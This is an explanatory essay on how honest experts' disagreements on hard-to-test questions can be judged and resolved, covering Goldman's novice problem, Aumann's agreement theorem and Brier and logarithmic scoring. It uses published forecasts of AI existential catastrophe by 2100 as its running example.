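# Resolving Disagreement Between Honest Experts on Questions That Are Hard to Test

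## Two honest experts and a question that cannot be checked soon

Expert disagreement occurs when people with real competence in a field give incompatible answers to the same question. It is studied in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, and in the more practical study of forecasting and risk. Such disagreements often resolve themselves. If two meteorologists differ about tomorrow's weather, everyone will know by tomorrow evening who was right. A question is hard to test when its answer will not become known soon enough, clearly enough or often enough for the people who answer it to correct their views. Anyone who has to act on such a question, whether a minister, a voter or a specialist from a neighbouring field, must decide how far to believe each expert before the answer is known.

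Our example throughout comes from a 2023 study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups of informed people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. One group said 20%, about 170 times the other group's estimate of 0.12%. For convenience, we treat the groups as two people, a concerned expert and a sceptical one, and suppose that both are honest.

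### What the two numbers mean

Each figure is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. The credence someone holds before a particular piece of evidence comes in is their prior. How far the evidence should move them depends on its likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if one view is right, divided by how probable it is if the other is right. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

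new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the two experts see some alarming behaviour in an AI system and agree that it is ten times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. The concerned expert moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 10 to 4, a credence of 71%. The sceptic moves from about 1 to 830 to about 1 to 83, a credence of 1.2%. Both have updated correctly and agree on the strength of the evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Enough evidence would bring them together: three independent observations of that strength, including the first, would put the sceptic at 55% and the concerned expert above 99%. But moving the sceptic even to the concerned expert's starting credence of 20% would take evidence with a combined ratio of about 200.

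A good deal therefore depends on the priors, and careful people can arrive at very different ones. A common method is to pick a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand, and count how often the outcome occurred. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) applies this method to human extinction by 2070 caused by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The prior falls anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. Even the averages range from about 0.03% to 4%. That is a different question with an earlier date, but the spread is about as wide as the one between the two experts, and it arises before anyone argues about how AI systems behave.

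### The novice and the two experts

A novice listening to the two experts faces what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/two-expert problem. Novices either have no opinions in the field or do not trust them enough to use them, so they cannot start from their own beliefs about the subject, as a scientist grading a colleague can. Goldman asks whether someone can have good reason to believe one expert more than the other while remaining a novice, and he lists five sources of evidence that might provide such a reason. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes through the same list and argues that using any of the five well already requires expertise.

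A novice can start with the experts' arguments, but many of the premises are esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth the novice has no means of judging. The novice also cannot judge whether the premises support the conclusion when the opposing expert denies it. Goldman therefore suggests judging the experts indirectly. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows the subject better. This requires the novice to tell a real rebuttal from a merely fluent one. Levy doubts that novices can, because they can see only fluency, and a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly.

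Counting the other experts on each side can mislead, even though it looks easier, because some of them may add no evidence. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose an expert believes claims of a certain kind 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, so that her belief has a ratio of 4. A disciple who believes whatever she believes will agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement has a ratio of 1, and the total stays at 4 however many disciples she has. A second expert who is equally good and works independently would raise it to 16. A follower who agrees with her only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that figure is the same whether she is right or wrong.

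The novice must therefore know how the experts formed their opinions. Levy replies that scientists properly depend on one another all the time, that the right amount of deference varies between subfields, and that only an insider can tell it from herding. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a similar worry about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people who already believe the technology will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, where they hear the same belief from their colleagues.

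Goldman's next source is appraisal by those who certify experts, through degrees, posts, prizes and ratings. Using it requires knowing which certifiers deserve trust, and Levy points out that this is the original problem again, applied to certifiers instead of experts. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, nevertheless thinks institutional credentials are a layperson's best available guide. That is surely right for telling a physician from a quack, but in lasting disputes there are usually people with excellent credentials on both sides.

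Interests and biases are often the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Such pressures can distort a sincere opinion as well as produce a false one. The novice has to learn who pays whom and then judge which pressure distorts more. Levy thinks most people can't make that judgment, since mainstream scientists also depend on grants and want prestige. A bias common to an entire field is even harder to see, because every colleague the novice consults will share it.

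The remaining source of evidence is track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best of all. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If someone keeps making statements that novices cannot judge at the time and that later prove true, a novice can conclude that this person knows something, without learning how they know it. But the novice must be able to find the old statements and recognise which ones were right. Goldman admits that this is rare, since a juror, for instance, cannot go out and research the past testimony of two expert witnesses. Levy adds that visible success may be success at the wrong thing. If new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them.

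These criteria are also used outside philosophy. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for non-experts, turns several of them into plain questions, such as which side has more experts, while granting that no such strategy is free of problems. Levy accepts that people use these criteria, but holds that they only extend existing trust to new cases. Someone who trusts the wrong universities and journals will use credentials as conscientiously as someone who trusts the right ones, but will find more bad sources instead of more good ones. A novice who tries to do better by judging between the experts deserves no more confidence than a physicist who pronounces on epidemiology.

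Many of Levy's examples come from climate and vaccine disputes in which one side works to make the criteria fail, which honest experts would not do. But he also has an argument that applies to honest disputes: if the specialists cannot settle the matter, a novice has little hope of doing so. Fileva reasons similarly that if track records revealed the better position, the experts would have moved to it already. But a record could be informative and still move none of them, because, as Fileva allows, a norm of their profession may oblige experts to decide from the reasons in their field and not from one another's records. People can also create a record where none exists by having experts commit to precise, dated predictions that anybody can check. Levy's objection is strongest where nobody has done this or nobody can.

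In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls the extreme case a cognitive island, a field with no test that an outsider can interpret and no link to another field that has one. Particle physics is not an island, because although outsiders cannot judge its results, nuclear engineers rely on them, and anyone can see that reactors work. Morality and aesthetics may be islands. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fall somewhere in between. They have links to machine learning, whose products plainly work, but a working product is evidence that its makers can build AI, and only weak evidence that they can foresee what it will do to the world by 2100.

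### Why some questions resist testing

A distant date is the most obvious obstacle, but it does little harm alone. The Santa Fe eclipse will come after 2100, and nobody worries about the forecast because the same astronomy has already predicted a great many eclipses. A distant date is a problem when there are no similar questions with quick answers to practise on. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off: the questions that matter most may take decades to answer, by which time it may be too late to act, while the relevance of quickly answered questions to those that matter most is debatable.

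Other questions concern an event that happens once or not at all. An insurer can price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, which nobody has seen strike, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for AI catastrophe, because it has no close precedents and no physical model. The lack of precedents also means that experts have had little chance to learn from outcomes. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe review the research and conclude that experts' probability judgements are commonly poor in fields that lack background data or feedback on outcomes.

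Vague terms can make an otherwise easy question hard to answer. One reader of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues could not tell which ability a question referred to: an AI starting new copies of itself when someone deactivates one, or an AI infiltrating secured private computing clusters. The reader thought infiltration would be much harder for the most advanced models. Two forecasters who interpreted the question differently could give very different probabilities even if they agreed about everything else.

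Some forecasts also change what they predict. Karger and colleagues want forecasts of catastrophe so that people can prevent it, and a warning that succeeds will later look like a false alarm. If alarmed governments impose strict safeguards and no catastrophe occurs by 2100, the concerned expert can credit the safeguards and the sceptic can say there was never much danger. Each could have stated in advance what would happen with and without the safeguards, but only one of those two cases will occur.

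Finally, if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to see that the concerned expert had been right. Survival is the only result people could observe, and it would settle little. The concerned expert gives a century without catastrophe a probability of 80%, and the sceptic gives it 99.88%, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would end up at odds of 5 to 4 in the sceptic's favour. Any stronger evidence has to come from other observations along the way.

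### What the experts may be disagreeing about

Laypeople often attribute disagreement between experts to someone's lack of credibility. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) used a literature review and interviews to identify ten causes, including uncertainty and the type of evidence each expert relies on. What the experts disagree about also matters, because the remedies differ.

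Some disputes are about present facts, such as what a current AI system can do. The way to address these is for one side to run a test and publish the data, and for the other side to repeat it. Other disputes are about forecasts, such as a probability of 20% against one of 0.12%. For these, the two sides need to agree on exact wording and a date, then score the forecasts when the answer is known, or find an earlier event about which their predictions differ.

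Experts can disagree about an event's effects long after it ends. Levy reports that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected mortality, even though mortality is about as measurable as anything in social science. By one estimate, there were more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in the richer countries, but other researchers find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. Waiting will not settle the question, because nobody can observe the same years without the recession. A comparison would help, ideally a randomised one. Levy notes that to learn whether a mechanic replaces too many brake pads, one would have to assign a large sample of drivers to mechanics at random.

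Some conflicts disappear once the parties define their terms. Deroover and colleagues describe one source that calls wine good for the heart and another that links it to cancer. Both claims may be true because they concern different outcomes, though they seem contradictory to a reader deciding whether to drink wine. In the AI case, one expert might count a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive, while another might not. They should replace the phrase with a description of the futures they mean.

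Expertise in a subject may confer no authority on questions of value. Fileva describes a patient whose oncologist recommends chemotherapy that would cut the chance of a recurrence by 10 percent but make her miss months of work and suffer a good deal. The oncologist knows the risks and benefits, but how to weigh them depends on what the patient cares about, and even if all oncologists agreed, they could not settle that for her. Fileva also cites a study by Victor Fuchs in which economists broadly agreed on factual questions and split almost evenly on value-laden ones, which suggests that some apparent disagreements between experts are really about values. Two experts who both put the risk from AI at 1% could still disagree about whether to halt its development, and a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement. The remedy is for experts to state the facts and probabilities separately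 from their value judgments and leave the weighing to those who will bear the consequences.

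## What honesty rules out and what it leaves open

Calling the concerned expert and the sceptic honest means that each reports what they really believe. This is sincerity, which is different from believing what is true. Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, counts sincerity among the "virtues of truth", qualities that people show in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others. He pairs it with accuracy, by which he means the care someone takes over the evidence before accepting a belief. Someone can take that care and still be wrong. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a man who shouts a warning whenever he sees what looks like a bear, when each time it is an enemy in a convincing bear suit. He is sincere and as careful as anyone could be in his place, but he is wrong every time.

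### What a guarantee of honesty is worth

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions, and her beliefs are right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. If a listener is certain she is honest, her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, about 2.3, and should move the listener from 50% to 70%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that she would say yes whatever she believed, perhaps because her employer expects it. She then says yes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 if yes is the right answer, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 if it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the listener should move only to 61%.

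An opponent who is equally able and equally suspected of dishonesty now says no. The two statements are equally strong evidence for opposite answers, so the listener stays at 50%. If someone then proves that both experts are honest, each statement becomes stronger evidence, but the two still cancel out and the listener stays at 50%.

Proof of honesty changes what a listener should believe when only one side has it. If the expert who says yes is certainly honest and her opponent remains suspect, the listener should raise the probability of yes to 60%. Proof of honesty also matters when one side has more experts. With three independent experts saying yes and one saying no, the probability of yes should be about 71% if all four are suspect and 84% if all four are honest.

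The 30% need not be lies. An expert who would sincerely believe yes whatever the evidence showed would produce the same 0.79 and 0.51. A listener therefore needs to know whether an expert's belief responds to evidence, and cannot learn this from a guarantee that the expert is sincere.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Under certain conditions, honesty can lead the experts themselves to agree, since each can treat the other's opinion as evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. The credences are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann also assumes that both people are Bayesians, meaning that they revise their credences exactly as the probability calculus requires.

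The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's private information divides these situations into groups, and she knows which group contains the real one. Her credence in the claim must be the same in every group, say 80%, or it would not be common knowledge. Averaging 80% over all the groups gives 80%, so the claim's prior probability across the whole set is 80%. By the same reasoning, Bob's credence must also equal the claim's prior probability across the set. Since the set and the prior are the same for both, their credences must be equal.

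For example, suppose Alice and Bob both start at 50% and each receives a private signal. The signals are independent given the truth of the claim, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one signal tells us nothing more about the other. Alice's signal raises her credence to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and Bob's lowers his to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Because each knows that the other started from even odds, each can work out the strength of the other's signal from the other's credence. Multiplying the odds gives 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or a credence of about 63%. This is higher than the midpoint of 55% because Alice's signal was stronger. They can do all this by sharing only their credences, without describing their evidence.

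Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely cases, which can be pictured as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws card 1. Alice learns that it is 1 or 2, and would otherwise have learned that it was 3 or 4. Bob learns only that it is not 4. The claim is that the card is either 1 or 4, so Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob cannot tell whether Alice knows his, because the card might be 3. Alice would then think it might be 4, and if it were 4, Bob would be certain of the claim.

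Alice and Bob reach the same probability if they talk. Bob announces 1/3, so everyone can infer that the card is not 4. Alice repeats 1/2. She would have changed her answer to 0 if the card were 3, so Bob now knows that it is 1 or 2, and he also moves to 1/2.

Exchanging only credences can be a slow way to share evidence. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. One sees three heads and one tail, and the other sees one head and three tails, so their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. A single toss each could have produced the same credences, and since neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may lean towards their own figure. They will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised credences, but describing their tosses would bring both to 1/2 immediately.

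Agreement also doesn't ensure that the experts have used everything they know. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, note that the agreed figure can be far from the one that two people would reach by sharing all their information. In an extreme case, each privately tosses a fair coin, and the claim is that the two coins match. Both say 50% whatever their own coin shows, so repeating their estimates reveals nothing, even though their two results together would settle the claim. Frongillo and colleagues prove that people who nearly agree are close to the fully informed estimate when their information has diminishing returns, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other.

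### The charge that disagreements are dishonest

Real arguments don't work this way. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%. Alice takes this into account and answers 90%. If the two met Aumann's conditions, she should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she could not predict whether it would be higher or lower than hers. In an ordinary argument, she would be very surprised if he went above 15%.

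Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, conclude from this mismatch that disagreements can be dishonest in a special sense, when the main cause is that the disputants break standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to. They do not accuse people of lying, since most people in a dispute believe most of what they say.

They begin by arguing that Aumann's result holds even without most of his assumptions. People don't need to be sure of each other's honesty or know all of logic. They can even be full of biases, as long as some part of them tries to correct for those biases, like a chief executive who discounts reports from unreliable subordinates. But the result fails if people have different priors, so it matters which differences in priors people regard as legitimate.

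Cowen and Hanson doubt that people are born with an opinion on everything they will later argue about, because human DNA has too few bits to encode so many opinions. It could easily encode one general belief, that one is better informed and less biased than other people. Mood, framing and the order in which people hear the arguments then shift their opinions at random, and this belief keeps them from accepting correction from others.

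Yet people object to that belief when they see it in others. They complain about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who makes an engineering decision himself when his subordinates are better qualified. The usual complaint is that such people sincerely believe what suits them without good enough reason.

Cowen and Hanson think such complaints rest on a principle they call indexical independence. Alice's chance of being right depends on things like her experience and education, not on the fact that she is the one asking. If she thinks she reasons better than Bob, but admits she would have thought the reverse had she been Bob, her confidence rests only on which of them she happens to be. Cowen and Hanson apply the same idea to the origin of priors. If Alice believes she could just as easily have had Bob's prior, and he hers, she has no good reason to favour her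 own.

Cowen and Hanson also make a rough estimate. Suppose one person in ten thousand were free of this fault, and two billion people had a hundred long conversations each. About a thousand pairs should have recognised each other and stopped having such disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships. This is weak evidence, since two people who quietly agree attract little notice. The argument from double standards is better, especially for hard-to-test questions. An expert with a long record of correct forecasts can use it to justify some confidence in her own judgment, because she would give the same weight to anyone else's equally good record. An expert without such a record needs another reason that she would accept from her opponent.

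### Whether experts can escape the theorem

Aaronson at first suspected that people fail to agree because agreement takes too long. He proved that talking, at least, is surprisingly cheap. For two people with a shared prior to come within a distance ε of each other, except with probability δ, it is enough to exchange a number of messages of the order of

1/(δε²)

however much each of them knows. To get within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, that is about a thousand messages, and each can be as short as two bits. In a 2015 talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson explains why. While the two are probably far apart, each message is likely to knock the listener's estimate up or down by about ε, and an estimate confined between 0 and 1 has room for only about 1/ε² such knocks.

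The guarantee limits the difference in percentage points, which is a coarse measure for the probability of a rare catastrophe. Credences of 9% and 0.12% are already within ten points of each other. For agreement to within a tenth of a point, the formula gives about ten million messages.

The calculations needed to reach agreement are harder than the conversation. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he grants that it is not practical. Later work has reduced this difficulty. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends the result to procedures that a computer can carry out, and *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes theorems that replace perfect Bayesian reasoning with calibration conditions, which require stated probabilities to match how often things happen. But on a hard-to-test question, nobody can check directly whether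 the experts are calibrated.

Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* also challenges the theorem, showing that two people who share a prior can still disagree if they do not have common knowledge that they share it. In his example, Evens and Odds estimate the probability that a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns which pair it belongs to (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6), so he always says 1/2. Odds learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). If it is low, he has the same prior as Evens, with every number equally likely, and says 1/3. If it is high, he has a prior on which 5 is four times as likely as any other number, and he again says 1/3.

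Suppose the number is 1. Both characters then have the same prior and reason correctly, and their credences are common knowledge because each would hold the same credence whatever the number was. Yet they disagree. If Odds's prior had treated all numbers equally in every case, he would have said 2/3 if the number were high. His answer of 1/3 would then have made it public that the number was low, and when Evens stayed at 1/2, Odds could have ruled out 3 and moved to 1/2 himself. As things are, neither learns anything from the other's credence, so they continue to disagree.

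Experts are often in a similar position. When the sceptic hears the other expert say "20%", he cannot tell how much of that figure comes from evidence he lacks and how much from a prior he would reject. The two experts can remedy this by publishing their priors and their evidence separately.

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge, or any approximation to it. Two contestants on a game show, Roman and Columba, look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Both can see that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But for all Roman knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Columba, in which case, for all she knows, it looks 298 cm tall to him. Repeating this step about 200 times brings the height down to 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than that.

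Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) give a partial answer in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. They prove that if two people with a common prior have approximate common knowledge of their credences, in a sense they define, those credences can differ only by a limited amount, which depends on how good the approximation is. This will not satisfy Lederman, who denies that people have even approximate common knowledge. Still, a lack of common knowledge would be an odd explanation for the gap between 20% and 0.12%. If two experts have published their figures and replied to each other, their disagreement is unlikely to come from doubt at the tenth level of "she knows that he knows".

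Differing priors are a much better explanation. Aumann reports the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He concedes that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect one another do disagree strongly. He does not consider this conclusive, because even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of systematic bias.

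Aaronson concludes that assuming a common prior is misguided. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts that people share one, and he can find nothing that would determine what that prior would be. One proposal assigns higher probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could generate, but the prior then depends on which programming language is used.

This is a good defence of the claim that two people can disagree without either making a mistake. It does not fully answer Cowen and Hanson, who ask whether people would accept the same excuse from an opponent. In his talk, Aaronson takes much of their point as advice that people should ask whether they would still defend an opinion if they had been born as someone else. An expert may be entitled to her prior, but her holding it is not in itself a reason for anyone else to adopt it.

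### What can still divide honest people

Besides different priors, the most obvious cause of disagreement is that one expert has evidence the other lacks. Some of it is confidential, and some consists of impressions from years of work that she can hardly put into words. Her opponent hears her conclusion and has to guess how much evidence supports it, like the person who does not know how many times the other has tossed the coin.

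People also differ in skill. Cowen and Hanson describe two witnesses to a speeding car, one with perfect eyesight and one short-sighted. Both should give more weight to the witness with good eyes, and if they dispute whose eyes are better, they can look at who wears glasses. Nobody has a similar check for judgments about the world in 2100, so a dispute about AI easily turns into a dispute about who has better judgment, with no agreed way to settle it.

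Self-deception is harder to deal with because the person affected is sincere. It can also help them. A salesman sells more if he believes in his product, and a scientist who overrates her project may work harder on it. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

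Asking people whether they are biased does not help much. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were objective, even after reading how the bias could have affected them. So when an honest expert says she has examined her motives, this is poor evidence that they have not affected her judgment.

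Finally, a field can lean one way because of who enters it, even if everyone in it is honest and reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor have this worry about AI research. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 capable people consider a danger and 100 of them find it serious. If 80 of those 100 go on to study it professionally, but only 45 of the other 900 do, 64% of the field's 125 members will find the danger serious, compared with 10% of everyone who considered it. The reverse can happen in a profession that attracts people who think its products are harmless. To correct for this effect, a listener would want to know what the members believed before they joined and what equally capable people who went elsewhere think.

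### Judging honesty from outside

Most people are poor at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies with more than 24,000 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so an impression that someone is truthful has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 (0.61/0.53). If the suspect expert above seemed truthful, the chance that she is insincere would fall from 30% to about 27%, and the weight of her testimony would rise from 1.55 to 1.6.

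Self-deception is even less likely to show in someone's manner. Cowen and Hanson list commonly suggested signs of it, including self-interest, emotional arousal and unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, but say these still need verification. They also expect people to pick whichever signs count against their opponents.

Experts' behavior over time is better evidence, especially behavior that would be difficult for someone whose beliefs never respond to evidence, such as conceding a point. Aaronson says that in mathematics and science he often sees two people arguing furiously at a blackboard who, five minutes later, have swapped positions and are arguing just as furiously. In political discussions, he says, the best one usually sees is a trade, in which each side grants something because the other has. Such a trade shows good manners, and perhaps a wish to end the argument. An expert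 shows that she responds to evidence when an argument or a result leads her to concede something that weakens her own main conclusion.

An expert can also say in advance what would change her mind. This is more useful if she names a result that she thinks has a fair chance of occurring, rather than one she is sure will never happen, and describes it precisely enough for her opponent to hold her to it.

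Publishing one's own errors is probably the most telling of the three, because an expert has to look for her mistakes before she can publish them, and self-deception tends to keep her from looking. Publishing them also gives her critics material to use against her. But people can learn to perform any of these acts for an audience that rewards them, for example by confessing to small errors and keeping quiet about large ones.

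An expert who sincerely does all this may still be wrong, like the man with the bear. Her conduct still counts in her favour because it reduces the chance that she would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, out of dishonesty or a fixed belief. If both experts behave this way, each one's testimony is stronger evidence, but the two still cancel out. If only one does, the listener has a reason to lean towards that expert. In the example above, this moves the listener from 50% to at most 60%.

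## How a track record is scored and how many questions it takes

To move further than 60%, a listener needs evidence of how often each expert is right. Goldman thought track records might be the best such evidence, but few experts have one that anybody can score. Most have only made remarks, which someone must turn into forecasts before scoring them.

### From a remark to a score

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that published the estimate, took the phrase to mean about 65%. Collins reports in *Words of estimative probability* that members of the estimates board gave Kent figures from 20% to 80%. When the CIA surveyed analysts about such phrases, only 49% gave "serious possibility" a figure within ten points of the most common answer. The board could have claimed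 to have meant 80% if the attack came and 20% if it did not.

A forecaster prevents this by fixing the exact claim, its deadline and the rule for deciding whether it came true, and then stating a probability. The estimate might have read, "There is a 20% chance that Soviet ground troops will enter Yugoslavia before 31 December 1951, as reported by at least two of these three newspapers." The question has resolved once someone has applied the rule and recorded the answer. Even careful wording sometimes fails. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that Metaculus, a professionally curated forecasting site, annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

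The most popular score comes from a meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. If the forecaster says q, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty is

(q − x)²

averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's own version also counts the error on "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

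Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they thought. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters can never expect to do better by reporting something other than their real credence, and strictly proper if they would always expect to do worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

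p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the penalty were the distance between q and x instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

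The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes football forecasting contests among mathematicians at the University of York in which several players scored minus infinity because they gave a probability of 1 to a result that didn't happen.

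The choice of score matters for rare events. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the difference of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, because the first expert gave the event ten times the probability. Over a whole record, the difference between the experts' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their two sets of forecasts, so it measures how strongly the record favors one expert's probabilities over the other's.

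### Calibration and telling events apart

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, is easy to mistake for skill. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A better forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but separates days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely, an ability called resolution.

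The Brier score counts both abilities. MacKay gives the standard breakdown:

penalty = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the penalty for always stating the overall frequency, here 0.25. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency in each group of forecasts and the overall frequency. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.4² = 0.16 for the second, so their penalties are 0.25 and 0.09. If the second forecaster had overconfidently said 99% and 1% on the same days, miscalibration would have added 0.09², or about 0.008, to the penalty. Those forecasts would still be far more useful than always saying 50%.

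A reader who looks only at a calibration chart can pick the wrong expert. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred will. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else looks less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won, not 10%. But the second set of forecasts is more informative and has the lower total Brier penalty, 0.85 against 0.99.

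### How many questions it takes

Suppose expert A says 80% and expert B says 60% on every question in a long run of independent questions, and that 80% of the events do happen. Each event that happens is evidence for A with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Each that fails to happen is evidence for B, because A gave that outcome 20% and B gave it 40%, a ratio of 1/2. The average logarithm of the ratio is

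0.8 × ln(4/3) + 0.2 × ln(1/2) ≈ 0.092

per question. Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching it takes about 33 questions on average.

Luck can easily change this result. After 33 questions, the record favours A only if at least 24 of the events happened, and it reaches 20 to 1 in her favour only if at least 27 did. The chance of 27 or more is about one half, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that 23 or fewer happen and the record favours B. After 100 questions, the chance that it favours B is about 1%.

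The number of questions depends heavily on how far apart the experts are:

| Expert A, who is right | Expert B | Average log ratio per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.092 | 33 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.026 | 116 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0031 | 960 |
| 20% | 0.12% | 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.12% | 20% | 0.22 | 14 |

The last two rows use the concerned expert's and the sceptic's figures. The two experts disagree so strongly that 4 to 14 independent questions like theirs would be enough, whichever of them is right. But there is only one such question, and they may give much more similar answers to questions that resolve sooner.

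All this assumes that one expert is exactly right. If the true rate were about 71%, A and B would do equally well in the long run, and no number of questions would show that one was better. That would be correct, since neither would deserve more trust than the other.

Published estimates of the number of questions vary for the same reason. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, while FutureSearch says it takes more than 1,000 hard ones to tell a good forecaster from a great one. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is always off by 10 points on events with a true probability of 50% has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, a conventional significance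 test on 100 questions detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

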